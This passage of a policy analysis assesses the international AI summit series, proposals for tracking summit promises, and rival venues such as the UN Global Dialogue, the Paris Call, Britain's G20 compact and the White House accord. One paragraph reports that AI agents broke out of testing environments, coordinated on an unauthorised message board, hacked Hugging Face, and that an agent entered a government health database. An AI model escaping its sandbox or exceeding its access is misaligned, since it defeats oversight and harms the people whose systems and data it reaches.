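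Both groups were right, and the response should match the quality of the test. A shaky result is enough to require a company to notify a government and test further, since a false alarm would do little harm, but it isn't enough on its own to stop the company's work for a year. A clean result also offers little reassurance if the model may have recognised the test.

The remaining complaint is that nobody elected the experts, which is true. The participants in Palaiseau accepted that any answer to "how safe is safe enough?" rests on value judgements, which a precise-looking number can hide. The experts are also unrepresentative. Among those in the OECD survey who gave their location, 61 percent were in the United States, the UK or France. The UN panel is far more diverse, but its members have no more right than anyone else to decide how much risk other people should accept.

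Even without that right, experts could give ministers two or three versions of a threshold, with estimates of what each would cost and how often it would miss a dangerous model. Ministers could then choose one and defend it at home. The ozone treaty's technology panel has done similar work for decades, but neither of the AI panels does it now.

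## How could the series be organised so that promises are followed up?

Nobody has the job of checking whether past summit promises were kept. The fullest plan for changing this is *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo that Velasco and colleagues published on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. It proposed that governments choose hosts two years ahead, keep a small permanent team, and bring together a core group of leading AI countries between summits. Hosts now get more notice, but most of the other proposals have not been carried out.

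The memo has thirty authors, several of whom have been involved in the summits. Henry de Zoete led the British preparations for Bletchley Park and was one of the UK's chief negotiators for Seoul. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, and Chinese signatories are unusual for a plan of this kind. The memo includes a note that not all thirty agree with every recommendation.

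### Five choices

Velasco and colleagues split the problem into five choices.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | fixed rotation; bids and a vote; turns by region; joint hosting | turns by region, with bids within each region, two years ahead |
| Secretariat | the host's own staff; a small lasting team plus the host's staff; an independent permanent office | a small lasting team plus the host's staff |
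| Participants | the host's choice; fixed membership; a core group plus guests; every country | two tracks, one for a core group and one for a wider group |
| Agenda | the host's choice; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts together; a steering committee | three successive hosts together, with a roadmap for several years |
| Frequency | annual, with working groups in between; about every six months; annual, with a core-group meeting in between | annual, with a core-group meeting in between |

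A fixed hosting rotation like the G7's is predictable, but a country's turn may come when it is not ready. Bidding, as for the UN climate conferences, finds hosts with money and commitment, but it favours rich countries and can cause bad feeling among governments. Rotating by region gives more parts of the world a chance to host, while joint hosting shares the cost but risks deadlock if the hosts disagree. Combining bids with regional rotation is a reasonable compromise. Bidding could also help with follow-up, because governments could ask each candidate what it would do about old promises before voting. Japan, which has spent a year asking to host, would have a strong incentive to give a good answer.

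The secretariat matters most for follow-up, since its staff could track commitments as well as handle logistics. A host that does everything itself is cheap and flexible, but records get lost when its officials move on. An independent office would keep the best records, but it would need funding and a long negotiation, and some governments might not trust the organisation that housed it. China, for example, is not a member of the OECD. Velasco and colleagues therefore prefer a few permanent staff who work with a team from each host, and would add more staff only if the series grew.

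Governments normally set up an organisation by treaty, and its secretariat then runs the meetings, as with the UN climate talks. The AI summits already exist, so governments would instead be creating an office to serve them. The memo gives no budget or location for the office, and these could easily take longer to settle than the rest of the plan.

Britain already has some of the staff needed to track promises, because it runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report and coordinates the network of institutes. But neither team has that task, and giving it to British officials would raise the same problem of trust as giving it to the OECD.

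For the agenda, Velasco and colleagues suggest a "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts prepare summits together. They borrowed the idea from the EU, where three governments that hold the Council presidency in succession agree an 18-month programme, which covers their three six-month terms. Three annual summits span at least two years, so the troika would need a longer plan. In an earlier essay, Velasco had suggested concrete goals for three to five years, and working groups that continue from one summit to the next.

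It's less clear who would make the final decisions. The troika would contribute to the agenda and a committee of core-group countries would decide the part on frontier AI, but each host would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables". This exception is big enough that France could still have left risk thresholds out of the Paris statement, although it would have had to explain itself to the committee.

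Summits were taking place every six to nine months when the memo appeared. Velasco and colleagues thought that pace strained hosts and left too little time to carry out promises. They recommended an annual summit, with a smaller meeting in between where ministers and technical experts from the core group would check progress and discuss the latest science. This meeting would probably do more for follow-up than any other part of the plan, because officials would know when other governments expected to hear from them. At the nuclear summits, a similar deadline led governments to write reports that no law required.

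### Two tracks and a core group

Track 1 would deal with the governance of frontier AI, including cross-border risks and differences between national rules. Track 2 would cover how advanced AI can serve the public and would involve a much wider set of countries. Any political declaration should concentrate on Track 1.

A country could qualify for Track 1 through its AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its experts or its regulation, and governments would review the criteria from time to time. The memo's provisional list has sixteen members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

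The sixteen members are the eleven signatories of the Seoul leaders' declaration plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Seven of them are European, because the EU has a place alongside five of its member states. The group includes no African or Latin American country, although Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and Brazil was at Bletchley Park.

The list also conflicts with the hosting plan. Only core-group countries could bid, so the regional rotation would never include Africa or Latin America. Switzerland isn't on the list either, so it could not have hosted in 2027, even though Velasco and colleagues recommend neutral venues to keep the major AI powers involved. Letting any country bid and having the core group choose between the bids would solve both problems.

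#### A seat for the companies

The leading AI companies would also join Track 1, as members or, if only countries can be members, as observers. Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart, who co-wrote the memo, worked for Google DeepMind. Another co-author, Nicolas Miailhe, ran PRISM Eval, a start-up that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses and could gain from greater government interest in testing. The memo lists all these affiliations.

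Including the companies makes sense because they build the systems under discussion and there are only a handful of them. Velasco also argues that a forum centred on governments, like the G7, could not have produced the Seoul commitments.

But the core group would also track whether companies had kept those commitments. When British parliamentarians complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google would have been present while governments discussed the complaint. The memo leaves the Track 1 agenda to countries but sets no limits on what company observers could do. Companies should attend to answer questions but have no part in deciding whether they kept their commitments.

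Civil society groups would get less, since Track 1 has no seat for them. Velasco's essay suggested equal representation for different kinds of participants on planning committees, with governments making the final decisions. The gap matters more after the New Delhi summit, which critics accused of corporate capture and of physically excluding civil society, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026).

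### Frontier AI or everything?

People who want to reform the AI summits disagree about how much the summits should cover. The narrowest option is the safety of frontier AI, as at Bletchley Park. A middle option adds the benefits of advanced systems, such as faster scientific discovery, as in Seoul. The widest option, closest to Paris, also includes questions that don't depend on frontier models, such as misinformation in general. Velasco and colleagues chose the middle option and divided it between their two tracks.

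Their main reason is that the summits compete with other events for senior people's time. Velasco named six that leaders already attend each year, including the G7, the G20 and the World Economic Forum. A prime minister asked to add a seventh will want to know what it offers that the others don't, and in early 2025 no other major forum focused on frontier AI. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, also recommended concentrating on advanced AI, but its support carries less weight because four of its five authors also signed the memo.

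Many people outside the leading AI countries have different priorities for the summits. At the Global Network Initiative's workshop in May 2026, participants wanted the summits to deal with existing harms, such as biometric surveillance, the use of communities' data without their consent, and data centres' demand for energy and water. African participants asked how poorer countries would get access to data and computing power. A government that lacks this access has little reason to send a minister to a meeting about thresholds for models it is unlikely to build.

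The Swiss seem closer to this view. Schneider said in New Delhi that Switzerland "very much welcomes and supports" the focus of the Indian summit. The Geneva theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", is broad enough to cover almost any topic.

The two-track compromise only partly settles the argument, because Track 2 is also about advanced AI. A courtroom tool like Adalat AI, which needs few resources, might fit neither track, though a host could still add it as an initiative of its own.

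The number of promises affects follow-up more than the number of subjects does. A summit can discuss everything from farming to cyber-attacks and still make only five promises, which one person could track. A narrow subject does help in one way, because the same officials and experts tend to come back, so some of them will remember last year's promises.

### A small group or every country?

Keeping the group small seems to help governments agree on more specific promises, but not to make them any more likely to follow through. The ministers in Seoul agreed on much more specific language than the New Delhi declaration contains, but they never produced the thresholds they had planned.

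The case for opening the summits to every country has weakened since the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Opening them would answer the complaint that a rich club is deciding for everyone else, but countries outside a core group now have somewhere else to speak. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* reports that representatives of more than 170 countries attended the UN dialogue. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted little progress on international governance from the huge gathering in New Delhi and argued that smaller and regional meetings had better prospects.

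However, shrinking the series now would be awkward, because most of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text would end up in the second track after a summit that India had presented as a step towards including them.

A core group would also need both the United States and China. Dennis and colleagues point out that the AI summits are the only AI forum outside the UN where China considers itself a founding member, and that China doesn't regard the G7 or the OECD as legitimate places to make global rules. This is a rare advantage and a good reason to keep the series going, though the advantage may be shrinking. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a policy dialogue in July 2026, describes the two countries as moving further apart.

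Governments could avoid the argument over membership by letting each promise have its own members, as the "gift baskets" did at the nuclear summits. Whoever signed a promise would report on it, and nobody would need to decide which countries count as AI powers. This would work well for sharing incident reports or testing models in more languages, but badly for a rule on when to delay a dangerous model, which would achieve little if the United States and China both stayed out.

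### A public record of promises

Some other proposals need no core group and hardly any staff. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, an essay on the OECD's AI blog from January 2025, recommends a central online platform that records discussions, decisions and action points. One reason it gives is that the summits have no permanent host institution.

Participants in the May 2026 workshop went further and wanted a public register of commitments with named owners and timelines, reviews halfway between summits, and some independent monitoring. They discussed several models, including the traffic-light ratings for the UN's reviews of countries' human rights records, and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which gets governments and companies to disclose payments for oil, gas and minerals. The Asian group suggested building accountability into proposals for summit sessions, so that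 every commitment would have an owner and a review process from the start.

The companies' pledge in New Delhi to publish data on how people use AI shows how simple a register could be. The entry would record that thirteen companies made the pledge, that the data is due at the Geneva summit on 21 June 2027, and that there is no common format. If reviewers had found at the halfway point, in October 2026, that the companies were planning to use incompatible categories, there would still have been eight months to fix the problem.

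Most of the columns would be blank for the New Delhi declaration itself. Publishing the blanks could also be useful, since few hosts would want their main text shown with so many.

Someone still has to maintain the register. Just after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI promised in *Building Momentum* to track progress on commitments from all the summits, past and future. It also planned regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss. The offer was welcome, but it included no date for publishing results. Partnership on AI would also be judging some of the AI companies it works with as partners. A university team like the G7 Research Group would be more independent.

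#### What to ask a future host

The OECD blog essay also proposes criteria for choosing hosts. A candidate should have a domestic record on AI, such as laws, protection for vulnerable groups and a body that tests advanced models. It should also take part in AI diplomacy and be neutral enough to attract both the United States and China. Membership of the network of AI safety institutes would help but would not be required.

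The essay names seven possible hosts: Singapore, Canada, Kenya, Brazil, India, Switzerland and Belgium. The list draws on a poll of over 800 people at a conference on AI and the rule of law, and on a consultation before the Paris summit. India and Switzerland got summits, and the Emirates, which were not on the list, got the one after that. None of these three hosts belongs to the network.

The criteria for choosing a host are sensible, but a candidate could meet them all and still ignore everything agreed at earlier summits. Governments could also require the host to hold a session reviewing old commitments and to publish the results.

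Dennis and colleagues suggested pairing a leading AI country with another country as co-hosts, which would give smaller states a turn while keeping the AI powers involved. The Geneva summit may come close to this arrangement if the United Arab Emirates, which is on the memo's core list, does co-chair it.

### What has happened since February 2025

| Recommendation | Latest known position |
|---|---|
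| Hosts chosen two years ahead | 16 months' notice for Switzerland, 22 to 34 for the Emirates |
| Bids, with turns by region | no bids or vote; Europe and Asia have alternated |
| Small permanent team | not created |
| Two tracks | not adopted |
| Troika | informal cooperation between hosts |
| Roadmap for several years | none; each host sets its own theme |
| Annual summits | 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva |
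| Core-group meetings between summits | none; open events in the months before Geneva |

The most progress has been in naming hosts further in advance. Velasco and colleagues wanted governments to name the next three within six months, by August 2025. India, Switzerland and the Emirates were all confirmed by February 2026. That was six months late, but it happened without any of the mechanisms in the plan. The six hosts from Bletchley Park to the Emirates also alternate between Europe and Asia, though this may well be a coincidence, and Africa and the Americas have yet to host.

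There has been much less progress on staff and planning. In a July 2026 update to their memo, Velasco and colleagues found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by hosts and an ad hoc secretariat, and argued that this limited its long-term impact. They again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. A month later, the Swiss cabinet decided the Geneva summit's direction and how to organise the work (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

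The pattern makes sense from a host's point of view, because announcing a summit early is easy and brings publicity, while a shared roadmap would take away some of the host's control over the theme. Velasco and colleagues expected this difficulty and wrote in the original memo that sustained political will would matter more than any particular design. The Swiss, who say they want continuity, may be more willing than most hosts to accept a shared roadmap.

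#### Is there a troika?

In practice, the previous, current and next hosts (India, Switzerland and the Emirates) all have a part in the Geneva summit. The Swiss Federal Council reported in January 2026 that it had prepared its bid in close collaboration with India. India was still involved ten months later, when one of its government offices helped to organise an official pre-summit roundtable in Bengaluru in the week of 30 November, according to IANS's *India, Switzerland explore partnership on trustworthy AI infrastructure* (2026). The Emirates are also helping in Geneva.

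Cooperation of this kind doesn't guarantee follow-up. India co-chaired the Paris summit, so its officials knew what governments had agreed there, but the declaration they produced a year later doesn't mention any earlier AI summit. The Bengaluru roundtable was about AI infrastructure, including data-sharing and the energy use of data centres. A troika would need a written task, such as publishing the status of the last summit's promises three months before the next one.

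#### Meetings between summits

The Swiss are holding a series of events before the summit called "Road to Geneva". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes them as open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, and intended to start discussions early. They should help the Swiss prepare, but no government has to attend and account for what it promised in New Delhi.

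Such a meeting is becoming more necessary because the gaps between summits keep growing, from about six months to nine, then twelve, then sixteen. Officials now have more time to forget their promises, and AI changes more between summits.

The series has once tried something close to an interim meeting. At the San Francisco conference in November 2024, which the British institute held with GovAI, companies gave detailed updates on their safety frameworks three months before the deadline. Most of the companies later published their frameworks, whereas ministers, who faced no comparable check, did not carry out their plan for risk thresholds. The companies had also made a firmer promise with a clearer deadline, so the conference doesn't fully explain the difference. It was still a cheap way to remind them that others expected the frameworks.

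## Do the summits still matter beside the G20, the UN and national deals?

The AI summits still matter, but less than they did, because governments now have several other places to discuss frontier AI. Between July and December 2026, they discussed it at the UN, in a joint appeal by 21 countries, at a meeting called by France, in an agreement between the White House and AI companies, and in Britain's plans for the G20. The summits keep one advantage. In New Delhi, the United States and China endorsed the same text in the same week that the leading American AI companies signed pledges. Those promises were weak, but none of the newer venues has matched that combination.

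Governments had new reasons to worry about AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University, describes how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. At the UN General Assembly that month, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

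### The UN: every country, few decisions

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. It is the first forum with a General Assembly mandate where all governments can discuss the subject together. More than 4,200 people attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the EJIL: Talk! international law blog. Technology companies, researchers and civil society groups also took part.

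The Dialogue can't make rules. Its first session led to an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia published on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the co-chairs wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua overstated how much governments agreed on in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), which reported that the Dialogue had called for a "collaborative global AI governance system".

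Participants differed on human rights, among other issues. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law in their statements. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Neither did Japan or Türkiye, so the split was not simply between rich democracies and everyone else. The legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! thought the Dialogue was more likely to make progress on access to AI, which came up repeatedly and fits the UN's work on development.

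The task will be harder at the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs, from South Korea and from Saint Kitts and Nevis, must get governments "to agree on common understandings" about their priorities. These understandings will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. The co-chairs are responsible for the task and have a deadline, but almost any statement could count as a common understanding. At the first session, the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) proposed measuring success by greater clarity about the opportunities and challenges and a willingness to keep working together, which is equally vague.

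Including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the least willing countries will accept, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out. The New Delhi summit had the same problem with about half as many countries.

The Security Council has far more power, since it can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, a briefing that France organised. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Because a government with that view can veto any rules for AI, the Council is unlikely to set them soon.

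### The call from 21 countries

Two days before the Security Council met, leaders and foreign ministers published an appeal of their own. The first version, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. There were 21 countries by the time the Dutch government published it on 22 September. They made three demands:

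1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

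The third demand revives the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul and adds a body to respond to them. But the leaders asked UN members only to "explore" creating that body, and they set no dates. In the first demand, they asked companies to include mandatory testing in their protocols, although only governments can make testing mandatory and most of the signatories lead governments.

The signatories are not only rich countries but also Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova. The United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 AI summit, signed too. South Africa and Türkiye signed even though neither had joined the New Delhi declaration, so stronger wording doesn't always put governments off.

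The countries that had not signed matter more, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. The signatories could still require testing of any model before it is sold in their markets, and the EU already has some power to do this under its AI Act, but they can't inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing without its cooperation.

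Campaigners had asked for more in 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", or limits to prevent universally unacceptable risks, and to back them with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. That deadline makes it easy to check whether governments have done so. By early December 2026 they had no such agreement, and no scheduled event could plausibly produce one in the remaining weeks.

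### The Paris Call

France, which was not on the September list, organised its own text seven weeks later. On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed the resulting Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six of those governments but adds a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI.

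The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of test results in a standard format. Developers also promised ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The text covers loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The statement from the same president's AI Action Summit 21 months earlier had left these out.

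The wording was softer than in the September call, though. Mandatory testing before release became a promise by developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", with "as appropriate" added elsewhere in the same sentence. The proposal for an international institution became "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The presence of companies is one likely reason, since they had not signed the September text. But France, Japan and the UK had not signed it either, and they may have wanted changes of their own.

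None of the promises in the Paris Call has a date, and the text sets no shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

The UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to seek an agreement on human control of AI. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and its leaders issue non-binding declarations by consensus.

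Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the plan on 30 November 2026 in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for a "Manchester Compact" around four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
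- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could fairly easily become checkable promises with the addition of a reporting deadline and a list of approved experts. The fourth is more of a hope. The first is as much a research problem as a policy, because nobody can yet guarantee that a very capable model will do what people want.

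Burnham also promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so anyone can soon check whether it has. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help with the second demand in the September call whether or not a compact follows.

Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations in Washington, Brussels and Beijing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The Chinese may not see it that way. In the same week, Burnham announced that the UK was building an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

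Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists other obstacles to the plan: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which would be the obvious fallback if the G20 can't reach consensus. But Britain already signed an agreement of that kind in Paris.

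Waiting for an international agreement can also delay domestic law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the UK government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. If the talks fail, the UK could reach the end of 2027 with neither an agreement nor a dedicated law.

### What Washington and Beijing want

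The American government rejects international rules but has obtained promises from companies at home. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

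These duties are easier to check than anything in the four AI summit declarations. Six named companies have to do two specific things by a fixed date, and anyone can ask in January who the auditors are. It is harder to say what an auditor can do after finding a problem, because the accord is voluntary. The duties also depend heavily on one administration's interest in them.

Trump's own position has varied. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the US far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

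This leaves Burnham little room. Washington might accept a Manchester Compact that asked other countries' developers to appoint auditors and report incidents, because that would resemble the American accord, but Washington would not accept a compact that created an inspector with power over American companies.

China, by contrast, wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and has also built groups of its own. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China and Zambia also lead a group of UN members that promotes helping developing countries build AI capacity. This appeals to governments that lack chips and trained staff, for whom the White House accord contains nothing.

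The United States and China can still deal with each other directly when it suits them. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" alongside the autumn's larger meetings. A working channel between the two countries with the most capable models could prevent more harm than a declaration with 90 signatories, but it would exclude everyone else.

### How the venues compare

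| Venue | Who takes part | What it can decide | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | governments, companies and others the host invites | non-binding declarations, company pledges | Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 |
| UN Global Dialogue | all UN members; companies and civil society attend | non-binding common understandings | New York, 3–4 May 2027 |
| UN Security Council | 15 governments | binding decisions, subject to veto | meets on AI when members choose |
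| G20 | 19 countries, EU, African Union | non-binding declarations, by consensus | Miami, then the UK presidency in 2027 |
| September 2026 call | 21 countries, European Commission | nothing; it is an appeal | open to more signatures |
| Paris Call | nine governments, nine companies | voluntary promises | open to more signatures; no follow-up date |
| White House accord | US government, AI companies | voluntary company duties | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

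Only the Security Council can legally bind governments, so the summits' rivals have little more formal power than the summits do. They differ mainly in who takes part.

### Is the summit series redundant?

There is a strong case that work on frontier AI safety is moving from the summits to other venues. The governments that hosted the first three summits are all pursuing it elsewhere, Britain through the G20, France through the Paris Call and South Korea as co-chair of the next Global Dialogue. The New Delhi declaration left out frontier AI safety, so anyone worried about losing control of AI had good reason to try another venue.

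More meetings also take more of officials' time. A small country with two officials who understand AI will have to prepare for New York in May and Geneva in June, while keeping up with whatever the British propose to the G20. Those officials could spend some of that time carrying out what their government has already promised.

But the newer venues could fade quickly. Burnham put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and the president after him can take it off, just as France took safety off the summits' agenda. The Paris Call has no second meeting scheduled. The AI summits have hosts for 2027 and 2028 and deal only with AI. The data on AI use that companies promised is also due in Geneva, and nobody would be waiting for it if governments dropped the series.

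The summits are not redundant as meetings, but their next declaration could easily be redundant if it is another general text about trustworthy AI, which the UN can produce with twice as many countries.

### Is it the only flexible meeting place that includes companies?

Taken literally, this claim is wrong. Companies attended the Global Dialogue, signed the Paris Call and made their most precise recent promises at the White House. Macron got governments and developers to sign the same text with only a video meeting.

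A better version of the claim is that the summits have gathered a more complete set of companies. The table shows what five of the biggest American developers joined. Its last column covers the duties due on 31 December.

| Company | Seoul commitments | New Delhi commitments | Paris Call | White House duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
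| Google | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Meta | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no |

All five signed at both summits, but neither of the newer arrangements includes all five. Three Chinese developers also signed at Seoul, while neither the Paris Call nor the American list includes any. The Chinese signatures achieved little, since none of the three published a framework, but American companies can use the absence of Chinese ones as an excuse to ignore a rule.

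The summits are also flexible, because a host can invite companies, universities and governments outside the G20, such as those of Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. But this helps only when the host has decided what it wants from its guests.

### Should the summits prepare texts for other bodies?

A small or specialised forum can write a text that a more powerful one adopts. In May 2019 the OECD agreed a set of AI principles. The following month the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them, which brought in China, a country outside the OECD. The summits have had a similar effect without planning to. Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California and the EU later turned that idea into law.

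More recently, the Paris Call's signatories cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul as groundwork and gave a role to the network of AI safety institutes, which leaders had first endorsed at the same summit. They did not mention Bletchley Park, the Paris summit of 2025 or New Delhi. They built on a pledge with a deadline and a body with staff rather than on the summits' declarations.

The weakness of this approach is that one meeting may not take up the work of another, as already happened with risk thresholds between Seoul and Paris. A text prepared in Geneva could likewise be dropped in Manchester, especially if the United States objected to it.

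It would therefore help if the summits drafted texts that other bodies already need. The Geneva summit opens seven weeks after the second Global Dialogue ends, too late to influence it but about three months before the review of the Global Digital Compact. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) places the G20 summit in Manchester. The Geneva summit will probably come before that too, since most G20 hosts hold theirs in the autumn. For example, governments and companies in Geneva could draft a common incident report, and the British could put it into the compact.

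Someone would have to arrange this in advance. The British government did not mention Geneva when it announced its plan for the compact, and neither did the signatories of the Paris Call.

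## What could the Geneva summit of 2027 deliver?

The Geneva summit could realistically deliver three modest results: a common form for reporting AI incidents, a public register of past promises, and a first step towards rules for extreme risks among the countries that want them. By early December 2026 the Swiss government had not committed to any of these. It had settled the date, venue, theme and leadership, but had not published a draft agenda or list of deliverables.

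### What the Swiss have settled

The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The office wants this framework to leave room for new developments.

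The second priority brings back the idea of safety, which the New Delhi declaration avoided, but applies it to how people use AI. Some of the risks that worried ministers in Seoul can arise while a company is still developing a model.

Fabiola Gianotti, the Swiss government's delegate, coordinates the preparations and has to suggest initiatives and outcomes. As a former head of CERN, she knows how to work with many governments. The government appointed her ten months before the summit, which is enough time to finish a small project but very little to start a large one.

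The best source on the format is UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of 2025 draft papers by the departments responsible for communications and foreign affairs, released under Switzerland's transparency law. The departments planned a week of events around a two-day core summit, with catering for about 2,200 people there and more than 10,000 participants over the whole week. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, holds its AI for Good conference in Geneva from 21 to 25 June, so many of the guests will be in town anyway.

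Officials also recommended inviting ministers instead of presidents and prime ministers, who would have added several million francs to the cost, mainly for security and protocol. They admitted that a leaders' summit would get more attention, but expected the difference to be smaller in Switzerland, which has no powerful president to host one. The government has since described the summit only as "high-level".

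Ministers can do useful work, as they showed in Seoul. But without national leaders, the Geneva summit would lack some of the pressure that leaders put on each other at the Nuclear Security Summits.

Working groups were supposed to make concrete progress before the summit, for example on declarations or agreements. The planning timetable had them starting in September 2026. The official summit page from August does not name any working groups.

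C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) announced one of the "Road to Geneva" events, a day-long conference near Lausanne on 10 November about how countries like Switzerland can depend less on American and Chinese AI.

There is one hint that the summit could produce a text. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), a report on a September speech by the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, has a heading about a Swiss "KI-Codex", or AI code. The official summit page does not mention such a code.

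### Where the money goes

The only itemised budget for the summit is a draft from December 2025, for 5.4 million francs including a 10 percent reserve. That is slightly less than the current estimate of about 6 million. These are some of its lines:

| Item | Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Palexpo, rent and services | 1,000,000 |
| Security, including cybersecurity | 600,000 |
| Communication and visibility | 575,000 |
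| Event agency | 500,000 |
| Lunches and coffee breaks | 375,000 |
| Campaign to secure the summit for Geneva | 130,000 |
| Working groups to prepare the content | 85,000 |

The Swiss planned to spend 85,000 francs on preparing the summit's content, less than a quarter of what they planned to spend on lunches and coffee. The money would pay for about five working groups to meet online and once each in Geneva.

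The comparison is a little unfair, because drafting a text mostly takes officials' time, and the departments pay their salaries outside this budget. Still, one meeting in person is not much for a group that has to agree on anything technical.

The summit could produce a good result on a small budget. Britain spent about 43 million francs on the Bletchley Park summit, according to UVEK and EDA, and a register or a reporting form would cost far less than a conference. But Switzerland can expect to launch a well-funded institution only if the money comes from elsewhere.

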